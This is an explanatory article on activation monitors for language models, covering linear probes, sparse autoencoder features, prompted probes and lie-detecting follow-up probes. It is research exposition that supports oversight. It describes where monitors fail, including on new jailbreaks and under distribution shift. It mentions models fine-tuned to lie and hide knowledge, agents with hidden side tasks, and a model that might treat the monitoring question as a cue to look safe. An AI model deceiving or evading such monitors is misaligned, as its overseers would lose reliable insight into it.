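# Sparse autoencoder features and task-specific prompts for monitoring language model activations

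## What is an activation monitor, and what do sparse autoencoders and prompts add?

An activation monitor is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal state while the model processes text. It flags states that match something the operator wants to catch, such as a false answer or a request for help with a cyberattack. The more familiar way to monitor a model is to have a second language model judge the text. That can work well, but Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that a comparably capable second model could double the cost. Their employer, Google DeepMind, now uses activation monitors to detect cyber misuse in user-facing versions of Gemini, its main language model.

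Researchers have proposed two additions to the basic design. The first uses a network called a sparse autoencoder to translate the model's internal state into a much longer list of more meaningful units. The second adds a prompt that names the monitoring task before the monitor reads the internal state. Tillman and Mossing (2025) compared the two at OpenAI, alone and in combination, in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*. Both additions require extra computation, while the plain monitor needs little and already works fairly well.

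### Activations and probes

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, several dozen in a large model. For each token, a layer computes an update from that token's vector and the vectors of the tokens before it, then adds the update to the token's vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced the picture of this running total as the "residual stream", which most later work uses. An activation is the value of the residual stream at one layer for one token. Because layers draw on earlier tokens, the activation at the last word of "Bob punches Joe" can contain information about the punch as well as about Joe.

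A probe turns activations into a probability. The standard choice is logistic regression:

p = σ(w·x + b)

Here x is the activation, w is a list of weights with one entry per dimension, and b is a constant. The product w·x multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The function σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)) then converts the total, w·x + b, to a number between 0 and 1. For example, if an activation has only two dimensions, x = (2, −1), and the probe has w = (1.5, 0.5) and b = −1, the total is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5. Since σ(1.5) is about 0.82, the probe gives an 82% probability that the passage is, say, harmful. The operator picks a threshold, and the monitor flags any passage that scores above it.

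The name "probe" comes from Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. An optimiser trains a probe on a set of labelled passages by adjusting w and b until the probabilities fit the labels as well as they can, while the language model stays unchanged. For a linear probe this is a convex problem, so the optimiser cannot get stuck in a solution that is only locally good. A probe measures whether a straight cut through activation space separates the two classes. A high score shows that the information is present in an easily readable form, but doesn't show whether the model uses it.

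Whoever builds a monitor must also choose a layer and a way to combine the many tokens of a passage into one verdict. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) tried several layers on held-out data and chose layer 31 of the 80 in Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. Kramár and colleagues also used a layer from the middle of the model. Probes can detect many kinds of things. *Undercurrent* (2026), which describes software for running probes on live systems, lists earlier work on whether a model "believes" a statement, honesty, power-seeking, and "sleeper agents", which are models with a hidden harmful behaviour that a trigger sets off.

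The main advantage of an activation monitor is that it needs little extra computation. The model already computes its activations in order to answer, so the monitor adds only the multiplication by w. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) calculate that a probe reading every layer of a 27-billion-parameter version of Google's open model Gemma needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier the size of the 4-billion-parameter Gemma needs about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many. *Undercurrent* explains that serving software mixes many users' requests into a single pass through the model and reshuffles them at every step, so some engineering is still needed to keep track of whose activations the monitor is reading.

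### Measuring a monitor

The usual measure of a monitor's quality is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a random positive example (a passage the monitor should flag) scores above a random negative one. Suppose three harmful passages score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three harmless ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The harmful passage scores higher in eight of the nine possible harmful-harmless pairs, all except 0.4 and 0.6, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Random guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

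AUROC averages over all thresholds, but a working monitor uses only one. Its performance at that threshold can be described by the true-positive rate, which is the share of harmful passages it flags, and the false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless passages it flags. In the example, a threshold of 0.65 catches two of the three harmful passages with no false alarms. Lowering it to 0.35 catches all three but also flags one in three harmless passages. Papers therefore often report the true-positive rate at a fixed, low false-positive rate, such as 1% or 5%.

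McKenzie and colleagues built probes to detect "high-stakes" conversations, those where the model's answer could have serious consequences. Their best design averaged an AUROC above 0.95 on the development datasets. Yet at a false-positive rate of 1%, their best probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes cases, against 55% for the best language model monitor they tried. If a service received a million harmless requests and a hundred harmful ones a day, a monitor with the probe's rates would raise about 10,000 false alarms to catch 43 harmful requests. That may be tolerable if an alarm only sends the request to a more careful check, which is the role McKenzie and colleagues recommend for probes, but it would not be if every alarm blocked a user.

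*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that a monitor with an AUROC of 0.998 may not be identifying malicious content. If the harmful prompts in a training set happen to be shorter than the harmless ones, a probe can do very well by measuring length. This is a spurious correlation, because length predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with harm.

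Spurious correlations cause problems under distribution shift, when the data a monitor is used on differ in kind from its training data. For example, the training prompts may be in English while users write in Korean. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts failed on very long ones, and that training directly on long prompts raised the cost of training more than tenfold. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026) gives other examples, including new jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards) and kinds of harm missing from the labelled set. Testing a monitor on such "out-of-distribution" data is more informative than testing it on new examples of familiar kinds, because attackers have good reason to try something new.

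### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

A trained probe is hard to inspect. Its weight vector w may have 4,096 entries, and a reader can't interpret a large weight on dimension 1,207 because that dimension has no single meaning. Individual neurons have the same problem. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

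The leading explanation combines the linear representation hypothesis with superposition. Under the linear representation hypothesis, a model represents a concept as a direction in activation space, and the activation extends further in that direction when the concept is more strongly present. Superposition is the idea that models represent more concepts than they have dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* showed in small artificial networks that this can happen when each concept is rarely present, though the concepts then interfere with each other somewhat.

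Rarity matters because concepts that are present at the same time interfere with one another. A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 directions at exact right angles, but for far more that are almost at right angles. Two random directions of length 1 in this space typically overlap by about 1/64. If 100 concepts are present at strength 1, their overlaps with any other concept add up to noise of about 10/64, or 0.16, which is small compared with a signal of 1. If 16,384 concepts were present at once, the noise would be about 2, twice the signal.

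A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to undo this packing. It is a separate network with two layers, which researchers train on a large collection of activations, with no labels at all. The encoder turns an activation x into a much longer list z, and the decoder tries to rebuild the activation from that list. In the notation of Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, slightly simplified:

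z = ReLU(E(x − c) + a)

x̂ = Dz + c

E and D are matrices of learned weights, a and c are learned constants, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each entry of z is the strength of one feature. The matching column of D is that feature's direction in activation space, so the rebuilt activation x̂ is a weighted sum of the directions of the active features, plus a constant. Training minimises

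‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the sum of all feature strengths, is a sparsity penalty that pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the penalty's weight. The network could lower this penalty without making the features any sparser by shrinking every strength and lengthening the decoder directions to compensate. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) prevents this by multiplying each strength in the penalty by the length of its decoder direction.

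Chen and colleagues give typical sizes of about 4,096 dimensions for the activation and 16,384 features for the SAE, with 100 features active for a given input. Some SAEs are much larger. Templeton and colleagues trained three on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest with about 34 million features. In each of the three, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4.

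SAE features don't capture everything in the activations. The three SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, which may leave up to about a third of it outside the features. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with an SAE's reconstructions, the model's predictions worsened to the level of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. Many features also go unused. In the largest Claude SAE, 65% of features never activated over a sample of ten million tokens, although Gao and colleagues reduced the figure to 7% by changing the training. A monitor that reads only features cannot use information the SAE failed to capture, which is an argument for reading the raw activations.

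Researchers also haven't settled what features are. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues left open whether models are in some fundamental sense composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact, though a convenient description might be enough for monitoring.

### Two ways to keep features sparse

As a side effect, the sparsity penalty reduces the strengths of even the features that should be active. Two later activation functions avoid this by changing how the encoder selects active features.

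TopK, which Gao and colleagues adopted for SAEs, keeps the k largest entries and sets all others to zero. The designer chooses the number of active features directly, so training needs no penalty term and minimises only the reconstruction error. JumpReLU, which *Jumping Ahead* (2024) introduced to SAEs, keeps an entry unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold θ and otherwise sets it to zero.

Suppose the encoder computes 2.3, 1.2, 0.4 and −0.5 for four features. ReLU keeps the first three. TopK with k = 2 keeps 2.3 and 1.2, and so does JumpReLU with a threshold of 1. If the third value rises from 0.4 to 1.9, TopK drops the 1.2 because it is no longer among the two largest, while JumpReLU keeps it. Whether a feature is active under TopK therefore depends on all the others, which is awkward for a monitor meant to follow a few features and skip the rest. Tillman and Mossing trained their SAE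 with TopK, keeping 64 of about 512,000 features per token, and then switched to JumpReLU for monitoring. They used one threshold for all features and set it so that 64 were still active on average.

### How features get their descriptions

Training gives each feature a direction and an index number, but no description of what it represents. Someone had to read the texts that activate feature 31,164,353 in the largest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet to find that it responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. Nobody can do this by hand for millions of features, so researchers use a language model instead, a procedure called automated interpretation.

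*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes the usual steps for explaining a feature. A program collects sample texts that activate the feature to different degrees, and a language model uses them to write a short description, typically 10 to 20 tokens long. The language model then gets only the description and some new text, and predicts which tokens will activate the feature. The description's score is the correlation between these predictions and the real activations.

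This test, called simulation, comes from 2023 work at OpenAI and is expensive. Paulo and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, describe a cheaper test called detection, which requires predicting only whether a whole text activates the feature. Detection is more lenient because the description does not have to identify the right word. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), using detection and open models together cut the cost about 150-fold. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025), describing and scoring 540 features cost about $50, including $45 for scoring. Each test in that paper used 50 texts that activate the feature and 50 that do not. Without the second group, a description that was far too broad could still get a perfect score.

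Many users skip these steps and look up descriptions on Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues SAE features. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) looked up feature descriptions there, all of which one small language model had written from the texts that activated each feature most strongly. Such a description is a hypothesis about the feature and can be wrong.

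### Adding a prompt

The other addition is a prompt, which changes the text that produces the activations but leaves the activations in their original form. In the version of this prompted probe that Tillman and Mossing favour, the model receives the passage followed by a question, such as whether it contains violence, and the probe reads the activation at the last token, where the model is about to answer. Tillman and Mossing suggest that the question leads the model to gather what it has computed about violence at that token. Like any probe, a prompted probe needs labelled training examples, and it loses some of the compute savings because the model has to process extra text. The obvious alternative is zero-shot prompting, which asks the model the same question and uses its answer, with no probe or training data.

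### The two claims

Supporters of these additions make two claims, one about readability and one about robustness.

Only the SAE features are claimed to make a monitor readable. A probe on SAE features attaches its weights to units that have descriptions, so a person can look up the features with the largest weights and see what the monitor relies on. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (October 2024), Bricken, Marcus and colleagues stated without qualification that classifiers built on features are interpretable and that those built on raw activations are not. They were writing about monitors for prompts related to biological weapons, and they asked readers to treat the results as preliminary. The claim depends on whether the descriptions are right and whether there are few enough weights for a person to read.

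A monitor with features or a prompt is said to hold up better under distribution shift than a probe on raw activations. Many features respond to the same concept across languages, as Templeton and colleagues observed in Claude 3 Sonnet, so a probe that relies on a feature for dangerous pathogens should still work on a request in Hebrew. But the probe still selects its features using the same training labels, and it can select a feature for an irrelevant quirk of the training data as easily as one for pathogens. The argument for prompts is that the question states the concept directly, so the probe has less to infer from its examples. Tillman and Mossing found the robustness claim better supported for prompts than for features, though they call their evidence "somewhat mixed".

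## How is a probe built on sparse autoencoder features?

An SAE probe is a logistic regression whose inputs are SAE features instead of raw activations. It is more work to build than a raw-activation probe because the SAE produces a separate list of features for every token, and each list may have hundreds of thousands of entries. Bricken and colleagues described the basic design in work on bioweapons classifiers. Tillman and Mossing rebuilt it for a ChatGPT version of OpenAI's GPT-4o and tested it on harassment, violence, wrong answers to factual questions, and the sentiment of film reviews.

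### The procedure

The builder starts by choosing a layer. Researchers usually train an SAE on the activations of a single layer, so this choice also determines which SAEs are available. Bricken and colleagues used the middle layer. Tillman and Mossing compared several evenly spaced layers and got the best results about 75% of the way through the model. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues built SAE probes for 113 classification datasets. They used layer 20 of Google's Gemma-2-9B, where raw-activation probes did best, and a layer halfway through Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, which did slightly better than the other layers tested.

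The SAE's encoder then converts each token's activation into feature strengths. The decoder has no role here, since the probe doesn't need the activation rebuilt. For a passage of 200 tokens, the result is a table with 200 rows and one column per feature. Pooling reduces the table to a single list for the whole passage. Max-pooling keeps the highest value in each column:

mᵢ = maxₜ zₜᵢ

Here zₜᵢ is the strength of feature i at token t, and mᵢ is its pooled strength.

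Fitting a logistic regression to all 512,000 or so features of Tillman and Mossing's SAE would be slow, so they rank the features by how much the pooled strength differs, on average, between the two classes of training passages:

dᵢ = |mean of mᵢ over positive passages − mean of mᵢ over negative passages|

They keep the Q features with the largest dᵢ. The ranking rule comes from *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), which used it to find individual neurons that respond to a concept. The rule scores each feature separately because finding the best subset of a given size is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in every case. As a result, it can select features that duplicate each other and can leave out a feature that helps only in combination with another.

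Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, point out another weakness of the rule, which is that it favours features with higher typical strengths. A feature that averages 10 on positive passages and 9 on negative ones gets a d of 1. A feature that averages 0.8 and 0.1 gets only 0.7, although it may separate the classes far better. Rescaling the features first would fix this. Tyagi and Heimersheim didn't rescale because their list had 1,024 features, and Kantamneni and colleagues had found that rescaling helps only when the list has fewer than 32.

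*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) instead ranks features by mutual information, which measures how much knowing whether a feature is active reduces uncertainty about the label. Another method is to fit a probe to all the inputs and keep those with the largest weights. In *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025), this method did better than the mean difference for very short lists, but the mean difference generally overtook it between five and ten inputs. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared much the same two methods on SAE features and found similar results, so the choice of rule probably matters little for lists of ordinary length.

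The number of features matters more in some studies than in others. Tillman and Mossing found Q = 1,000 roughly optimal for every size of training set, but performance changed little with Q. When they used all their training data, ten features were enough for a competitive harassment monitor. Kantamneni and colleagues found that using more features improved performance on almost all of their datasets. They used 16 features when they wanted a human-readable probe and 128 when they wanted performance.

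In the last step, an optimiser fits a logistic regression to the selected features by minimising

Σ (−log of the probability given to the correct label) + (1/C) Σ |wᵢ|

The first sum runs over the training passages. The second runs over the features and is an L1 penalty, which pushes many weights to exactly zero. Raw-activation probes usually have an L2 penalty, which sums the squared weights and shrinks them without setting them to zero. A larger constant C makes the penalty weaker, and Tillman and Mossing chose 0.1 for SAE probes. They saw no difference in performance between the two penalties, so the main reason to prefer L1 is that it leaves fewer nonzero weights to examine.

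### A worked example

Suppose the passage is "Bob punches Joe", with one token per word, and the probe uses three features. Feature 1 responds to physical violence, and the other two respond to unrelated things.

| | Bob | punches | Joe | Maximum | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 0 | 2.1 | 0 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| Feature 2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Feature 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.8 |

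With a constant of −1, the max-pooled score is 1.5 × 2.1 + 0 × 0.4 − 0.8 × 0.9 − 1 = 1.43, which gives a probability of 0.81.

If the probe reads only the last token, its inputs are 0, 0 and 0.9. The score drops to −0.72 − 1 = −1.72 and the probability to 0.15, so the monitor misses the punch. Retraining the probe on last-token values would change the weights, but the first two features would still add nothing to the score because their values are zero.

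Averaging over the tokens gives 0.7, 0.13 and 0.3, which give a score of −0.19 and a probability of 0.45. The average also shrinks as the passage gets longer. In a passage of 300 tokens with a single punch, feature 1 would average 0.007, while its maximum would still be 2.1.

### Why the maximum suits features

A feature is zero on most tokens, and a high value means its concept is present. The maximum over a passage is therefore a sensible measure of how strongly the concept appears anywhere in the text.

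Max-pooling the residual stream directly can lose a signal, because a single dimension has no meaning of its own. Suppose violence lies along the direction (1, −1), so that a probe with those weights detects it. One token has the activation (2, −2) and scores 4, and another has the activation (1, 3) and scores −2. Max-pooling each dimension gives (2, 3), which scores −1, so the strong signal from the first token is lost. The pooled vector combines values from different tokens into an activation that the model never computed.

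*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* describes the difference using the term "privileged basis", a set of axes that are each likely to have meaning. The residual stream has no such axes. In principle, rotating it and adjusting every weight matrix that reads from or writes to it would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. A linear probe could be rotated in the same way, but the maximum along each axis would change.

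Tillman and Mossing's results fit this account. Max-pooling improved their SAE probes substantially compared with reading the last token, but made their raw-activation probes worse.

Bricken and colleagues had earlier found that max-pooling allowed features to beat raw activations on all of their synthetic datasets. However, they also report that max-pooling helped raw activations, which the account doesn't predict. On a separate dataset labelled "human", reading the last token worked better than max-pooling. They weren't sure why, but suggested that max-pooling might overfit, since it gives the classifier about 100 times as many active features per prompt. This exception is a concern for monitoring because a deployed monitor has to read text written by people.

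Kantamneni and colleagues tested pooling on a random sample of 60 datasets. SAE probes that read only the last token beat the best last-token baseline 2.2% of the time, while max-pooled SAE probes beat it 19.6% of the time. The second figure fell to 8.7% when the baselines included attention probes, which learn which tokens to weight. Results on individual datasets suggest that pooling helps when a few words can determine the label. With one of the SAEs, it raised the AUROC from 0.67 to 0.79 for hate speech and from 0.76 to 0.85 for happiness in tweets. It lowered the AUROC from 0.81 to 0.74 for judging whether one sentence neither follows from another nor contradicts it, which depends on how the sentences relate and not only on which concepts are present.

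*AbsTopK* (2025), however, found averaging slightly better than max-pooling for SAE features on tasks such as identifying a text's topic or programming language. These are properties of the whole text, so averaging loses little. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) used raw activations to classify texts by environmental, social and governance content, and found max-pooling the best method for two of the three categories. Max-pooling raw activations therefore doesn't always cause the problems that the argument about axes gives reason to expect.

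A raw-activation probe can also avoid mixing dimensions by scoring each token separately and keeping the highest score. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) tested this, and it did worse than scoring only the last token in every case. But the paper fitted its directions only to last tokens, so the result shows that such directions transfer badly to other positions, and a probe trained on all positions might do better.

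### When the signal is at the last token

Film reviews were the exception in Tillman and Mossing's tests. With few training examples, the max-pooled SAE probe classified sentiment worse than probes that read the last token. An SAE probe that read only the last token did better than the max-pooled one, so the problem came from the pooling, not the SAE.

Tillman and Mossing suggest that the model has already summarised the sentiment by the last token, and that the other tokens mostly add noise. This makes sense for a review such as "The acting is superb and the photography is lovely, but the film is a bore." Max-pooling picks up two strong signs of praise and one of criticism, but discards their order and the word "but". The activations at the last token can reflect both, because the model computes them from the whole review.

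Smith and colleagues built probes for harmful intent in user prompts and found that max-pooling was only slightly better than reading one fixed position, the marker that closes the user's turn. They think the model gathers information about the prompt's harmfulness at that marker. A builder can check whether max-pooling helps by training both versions and comparing them on held-out data.

### Matching the SAE to the text

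Bricken and colleagues named pooling as one of three choices that made a significant difference to their classifiers. The other two concern the data. If the language model was trained on conversations with tags marking the human and assistant turns, as chat models are, the texts used to train the SAE and the probe need those tags too. Adding the tags to the probe's data improved the feature classifiers, and consistent tags also mattered for raw-activation classifiers. Tillman and Mossing followed this advice by training their SAE first on general text and then on conversations, and by placing each plain passage inside a user message before reading its features.

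The third choice was to include extra biology texts in the SAE's training data. This improved results on every dataset except, again, the "human" one. The extra texts were synthetic, like the datasets with improved results, so the SAE may have learned the style of synthetic prompts as well as their subject matter.

Smith and colleagues found only partial support for tailoring the SAE. Further training on chat data closed about half the gap between their SAE probes and a raw-activation probe, but adding the probe's own training prompts to the SAE's data made no significant difference. Chat data may help because some concepts occur mainly in chat. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* examined the direction in activation space that corresponds to refusing a request. An SAE trained on chat data reconstructed this direction more accurately, and with fewer features, than one trained on general text.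 The text mattered more than the model, since SAEs trained on a base model's activations for chat text did better than SAEs trained on the chat model's activations for general text.

Kantamneni and colleagues found that probes performed better on SAEs with more features active per token, while the total number of features hardly mattered. A very sparse SAE may be easier to interpret, but it passes less information to the probe.

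### Before or after the threshold

Tillman and Mossing replaced TopK with JumpReLU, which lets a monitor compute only the 1,000 features it needs and cuts the encoder's computation about 500-fold.

Gao and colleagues found that switching an SAE trained with TopK to JumpReLU preserves reconstruction quality if the threshold leaves fewer features active, on average, than in training, but reduces it if more are active. Tillman and Mossing's average of 64 equals the training value, so it is at the edge of the safe range. The switch is a standard step in a newer design, BatchTopK. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) explains that BatchTopK selects the largest values across a whole batch of tokens during training, so the number of active features can vary from token to token, and the finished SAE then uses a single JumpReLU threshold.

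A probe can also use the pre-activations, which are the encoder's values before the activation function applies its threshold and sets most of them to zero. Tillman and Mossing tried this because setting those values to zero discards some information. With max-pooling it made no substantial difference, probably because a feature's highest value in a passage tends to exceed the threshold. When both probes used only the last token, pre-activations let the SAE probe match the raw-activation probe on film reviews.

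Algebra helps to explain that last result. In the notation used earlier for the encoder, the pre-activations of the selected features are E(x − c) + a, with E and a cut down to those features. The probe's score is then

w·(E(x − c) + a) + b = (Eᵀw)·x + constant

This is a linear function of the raw activation x, with Eᵀw as its weight vector. A last-token probe on pre-activations is therefore a raw-activation probe that the SAE biases towards certain directions. It may learn a better direction from limited data, but it can't represent anything that a raw-activation probe couldn't. The usual SAE probe is a different kind of classifier because it includes two non-linear steps, thresholding and max-pooling.

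### Adding back what the SAE misses

Bricken and colleagues tested a way to give the probe information from the residual, x − x̂, which is the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. They trained a separate logistic regression on the residual alone, added its predicted probability for each prompt to the list of features, and fitted the final classifier as usual. In a test on Claude 3 Sonnet where the probe on features had done worse than the probe on raw activations, the extra input brought it up to the same performance.

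Bricken and colleagues also found that a probe on the residual alone performed about as well as one on the features or the raw activations. If the features had captured most of the relevant information, the residual should have done much worse. They suggest that this happens because the sparsity penalty weakens the features, leaving a small remnant of each one in the residual. In that case, the residual contains a faint copy of what the features already express, and the SAE may not have missed part of the concept. They didn't test this explanation. Repeating the experiment with a TopK or JumpReLU SAE, which largely avoids the weakening, would help check it.

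Smith and colleagues measured the loss by training probes on the rebuilt activation x̂. With the original SAE, these probes scored 0.002 below raw-activation probes on test data similar to the training data, but 0.048 below them on unfamiliar data, including new jailbreaks. The SAE had therefore discarded useful information, and ordinary test data would hardly have shown the loss. Adding the residual may recover this information, but it makes the probe somewhat harder to interpret, because the new input is a single number from a raw-activation classifier and has no description that a person could check.

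## How does a task-specific prompt change what a probe can read?

An SAE re-encodes activations the model has already computed and loses some of their information. A task-specific prompt gives the model more text to process, which can add information to the activations. Tillman and Mossing call probing with such a prompt "prompted probing".

### The procedure

Tillman and Mossing first turn the conversation into a passage for the model to judge. They replace the chat format's turn markers with the plain words "User:" and "Assistant:" and put the whole conversation inside one new user message, where it reads as quoted text.

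The builder then adds the monitoring question. Tillman and Mossing tried two templates for this. The prefix-plus-suffix template begins with a request to evaluate whether the following passage contains something such as violence, and to answer yes or no. The passage follows between a pair of tags, and then the question is repeated. The suffix-only template begins with the passage and puts the request and the question after it.

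Finally, a marker opens the assistant's turn, so the model's next word should be "Yes" or "No". The builder reads the activation at this last token, does the same for every labelled training passage, and fits the logistic regression to these activations. The monitor then puts each new passage into the same template. The model doesn't have to write out an answer. The same computation also produces its scores for "Yes" and "No", so anyone who runs a prompted probe also gets the zero-shot monitor without running the model again.

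The position of the question matters because each token can draw only on the tokens before it. A suffix leaves the activations within the passage unchanged, so only the tokens after the passage can reflect the question. A prefix lets the category influence how the model processes every word. Tillman and Mossing found that the prefix improved results only slightly, and they used the suffix-only template, which needs less compute, for their main experiments.

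### What the question can add

Tillman and Mossing suggest that the question makes the model gather relevant information at the last token. In support, they cite earlier work on sentiment, which found that models store partial summaries of a text at intermediate tokens, such as punctuation marks and certain nouns. Max-pooling SAE features also collects this scattered evidence, but more crudely than the question does.

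A question can also lead the model to compute something new. For example, a model may give a date for an obscure event without computing whether the date is likely to be right. Asking about the reply's accuracy starts that computation, which can draw on knowledge in the model's weights that no activation yet expresses. Pooling cannot do this, because it only gathers information already present at some token. Tillman and Mossing doubt that the difference matters much in practice, since unprompted methods could perform about as well in their tests.

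They also point out that if training has rewarded a model for deceiving its monitors, the monitoring question could act as a cue, and the model might then represent an unsafe passage as safe. A probe that reads only the original conversation gives no such cue. Nobody has shown a model doing this with prompted probes, but the possibility is a reason not to rely on them alone for a model that may be working against its operators.

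### Linear Artificial Tomography

The idea of prompting a model before reading its activations comes from *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023). The paper's method, Linear Artificial Tomography (LAT), takes its name and its three steps from brain imaging.

The first step is to design a stimulus and a task. For a concept such as truthfulness, the template tells the model to consider the amount of truthfulness in a text, gives the text, and stops where the model would state the amount. Zou and colleagues found that this template produced clear signals even with unlabelled texts, while striking examples without the template did not always do so.

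In the second step, Zou and colleagues record activations, usually at the last token, which is also where a prompted probe reads them. The token for the concept word also worked well in the middle layers.

The third step is to subtract the activations of one text from those of another, for many pairs of texts, and use principal component analysis to find the direction along which the differences vary most. If the texts in each pair are alike except for their truthfulness, this direction should correspond to truthfulness. A new text's score is the dot product of its activation with this direction. Between 5 and 128 texts are typically enough, and labels are used only to choose the layer and decide which end of the direction means "true".

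Zou and colleagues tested LAT on TruthfulQA, a set of multiple-choice questions that invite common misconceptions. Three sizes of Meta's Llama 2 chat model averaged 32% when the answer with the highest probability counted as the model's choice, and 47% when a prompt had the model rate the truth of each answer in words. LAT reached 57% to 61%, depending on which texts were used to find the direction. The models' activations contained information about the right answer that their outputs did not reflect.

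LAT may have outperformed plain questioning because the models tested were weak. When Tillman and Mossing repeated LAT on GPT-4o, it did no better than the model's own yes-or-no answer. They describe prompted probing as a simplified version of LAT that learns its direction from labels.

### Asking the model about its own answer

A related method is to ask the model about something it has just said. *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2025) introduced probes for deception. Its main probe reads the model's answer directly. A variant adds a follow-up question about whether the answer was deceptive and applies the probe there. According to Tillman and Mossing, the paper's probes performed strongly and often beat monitors that see only the text.

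Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their main probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers at a false-positive rate of 1%, but one of the figures behind this claim was too high. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) found that the released code set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens, although Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had described using the average score of each answer. With the threshold set as described, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive answers on the role-playing dataset.

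Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute also built a follow-up probe. Earlier researchers had trained a probe on ordinary answers and reused it on the follow-up question. Cooney and colleagues trained theirs on conversations that already included the question "did you lie?", reading the token where the model says yes or no. The training examples included lies the model then confessed to and lies it stood by, so the probe could not succeed by copying the model's answer.

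Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies and the share of honest answers that a detector classifies correctly, and guessing gives 0.5. On models that a prompt had instructed or pressured to lie, the follow-up probe had no advantage. Its median balanced accuracy over 31 models was 0.82, against 0.84 for a probe of the Goldowsky-Dill type. The follow-up probe did better on models fine-tuned to hide something, such as knowledge of the user's gender, and to deny it when asked. It scored 0.65 on these models, against 0.52 for the other probe. The follow-up question helped most where lying was hardest to detect, but 0.65 is far too low to trust the probe's classification of a single answer.

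Other results are also mixed. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) added the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and filled in the answer "Yes" before applying a lie-detecting probe. This made almost no difference when the training and test data came from the same source. When they came from different datasets, it improved detection for a Llama model a lot on one dataset, a little on a second and not at all on a third. It made detection somewhat worse for Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models.

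In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) made better use of the filled-in answer by running the follow-up twice, once with "Yes" and once with "No", and subtracting one probe score from the other. Anything in the conversation that raises both scores equally, such as an unusual topic, cancels out. The wording of the question made a large difference only for small models. In one test of AI agents with hidden tasks, changing the question moved the AUROC by up to 0.33 on a Qwen model with 2 billion parameters, but by at most 0.06 on models with 9 billion or more. Cooney and colleagues likewise found little effect on average when they asked about honesty or truthfulness instead of lying, with medians of 0.79 for both. But in a second set of agent tests with long transcripts, Hollinsworth and colleagues had to ask specifically about "a hidden side task", because more general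 questions led to false alarms.

### What a prompt costs

The amount of compute a prompted probe needs depends on how much text the model has to reprocess. Suppose a service checks a 2,000-token conversation for 10 categories of harm, using a 30-token prompt for each.

| Design | Calculation | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Separate full prompt for each category | 10 × (2,000 + 30) | 20,300 |
| Shared passage, one suffix for each category | 2,000 + 10 × 30 | 2,300 |
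| Suffixes that branch off the existing conversation | 10 × 30 | 300 |

The first row applies to any template with a category-specific prefix, since the prefix changes the activations of the whole passage. The second row describes Tillman and Mossing's suffix-only template, in which the passage is identical for all 10 categories, so the model processes it once, followed by 10 short endings. The model still has to process the passage again after answering the user, because the template changes the conversation's format. With only one category, sharing the passage saves nothing, and the first two designs both process 2,030 tokens.

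The third design avoids reading the conversation a second time. When a model processes text, it computes two vectors per token at every layer, called a key and a value, which it uses again when processing later tokens. Serving software keeps these vectors in a key-value cache so that the model doesn't have to reprocess the conversation for each new token. A monitor can run a suffix through the model using this cache, read the activation at the end of the suffix, and then delete the suffix's entries so that they don't affect the model's answer to the user.

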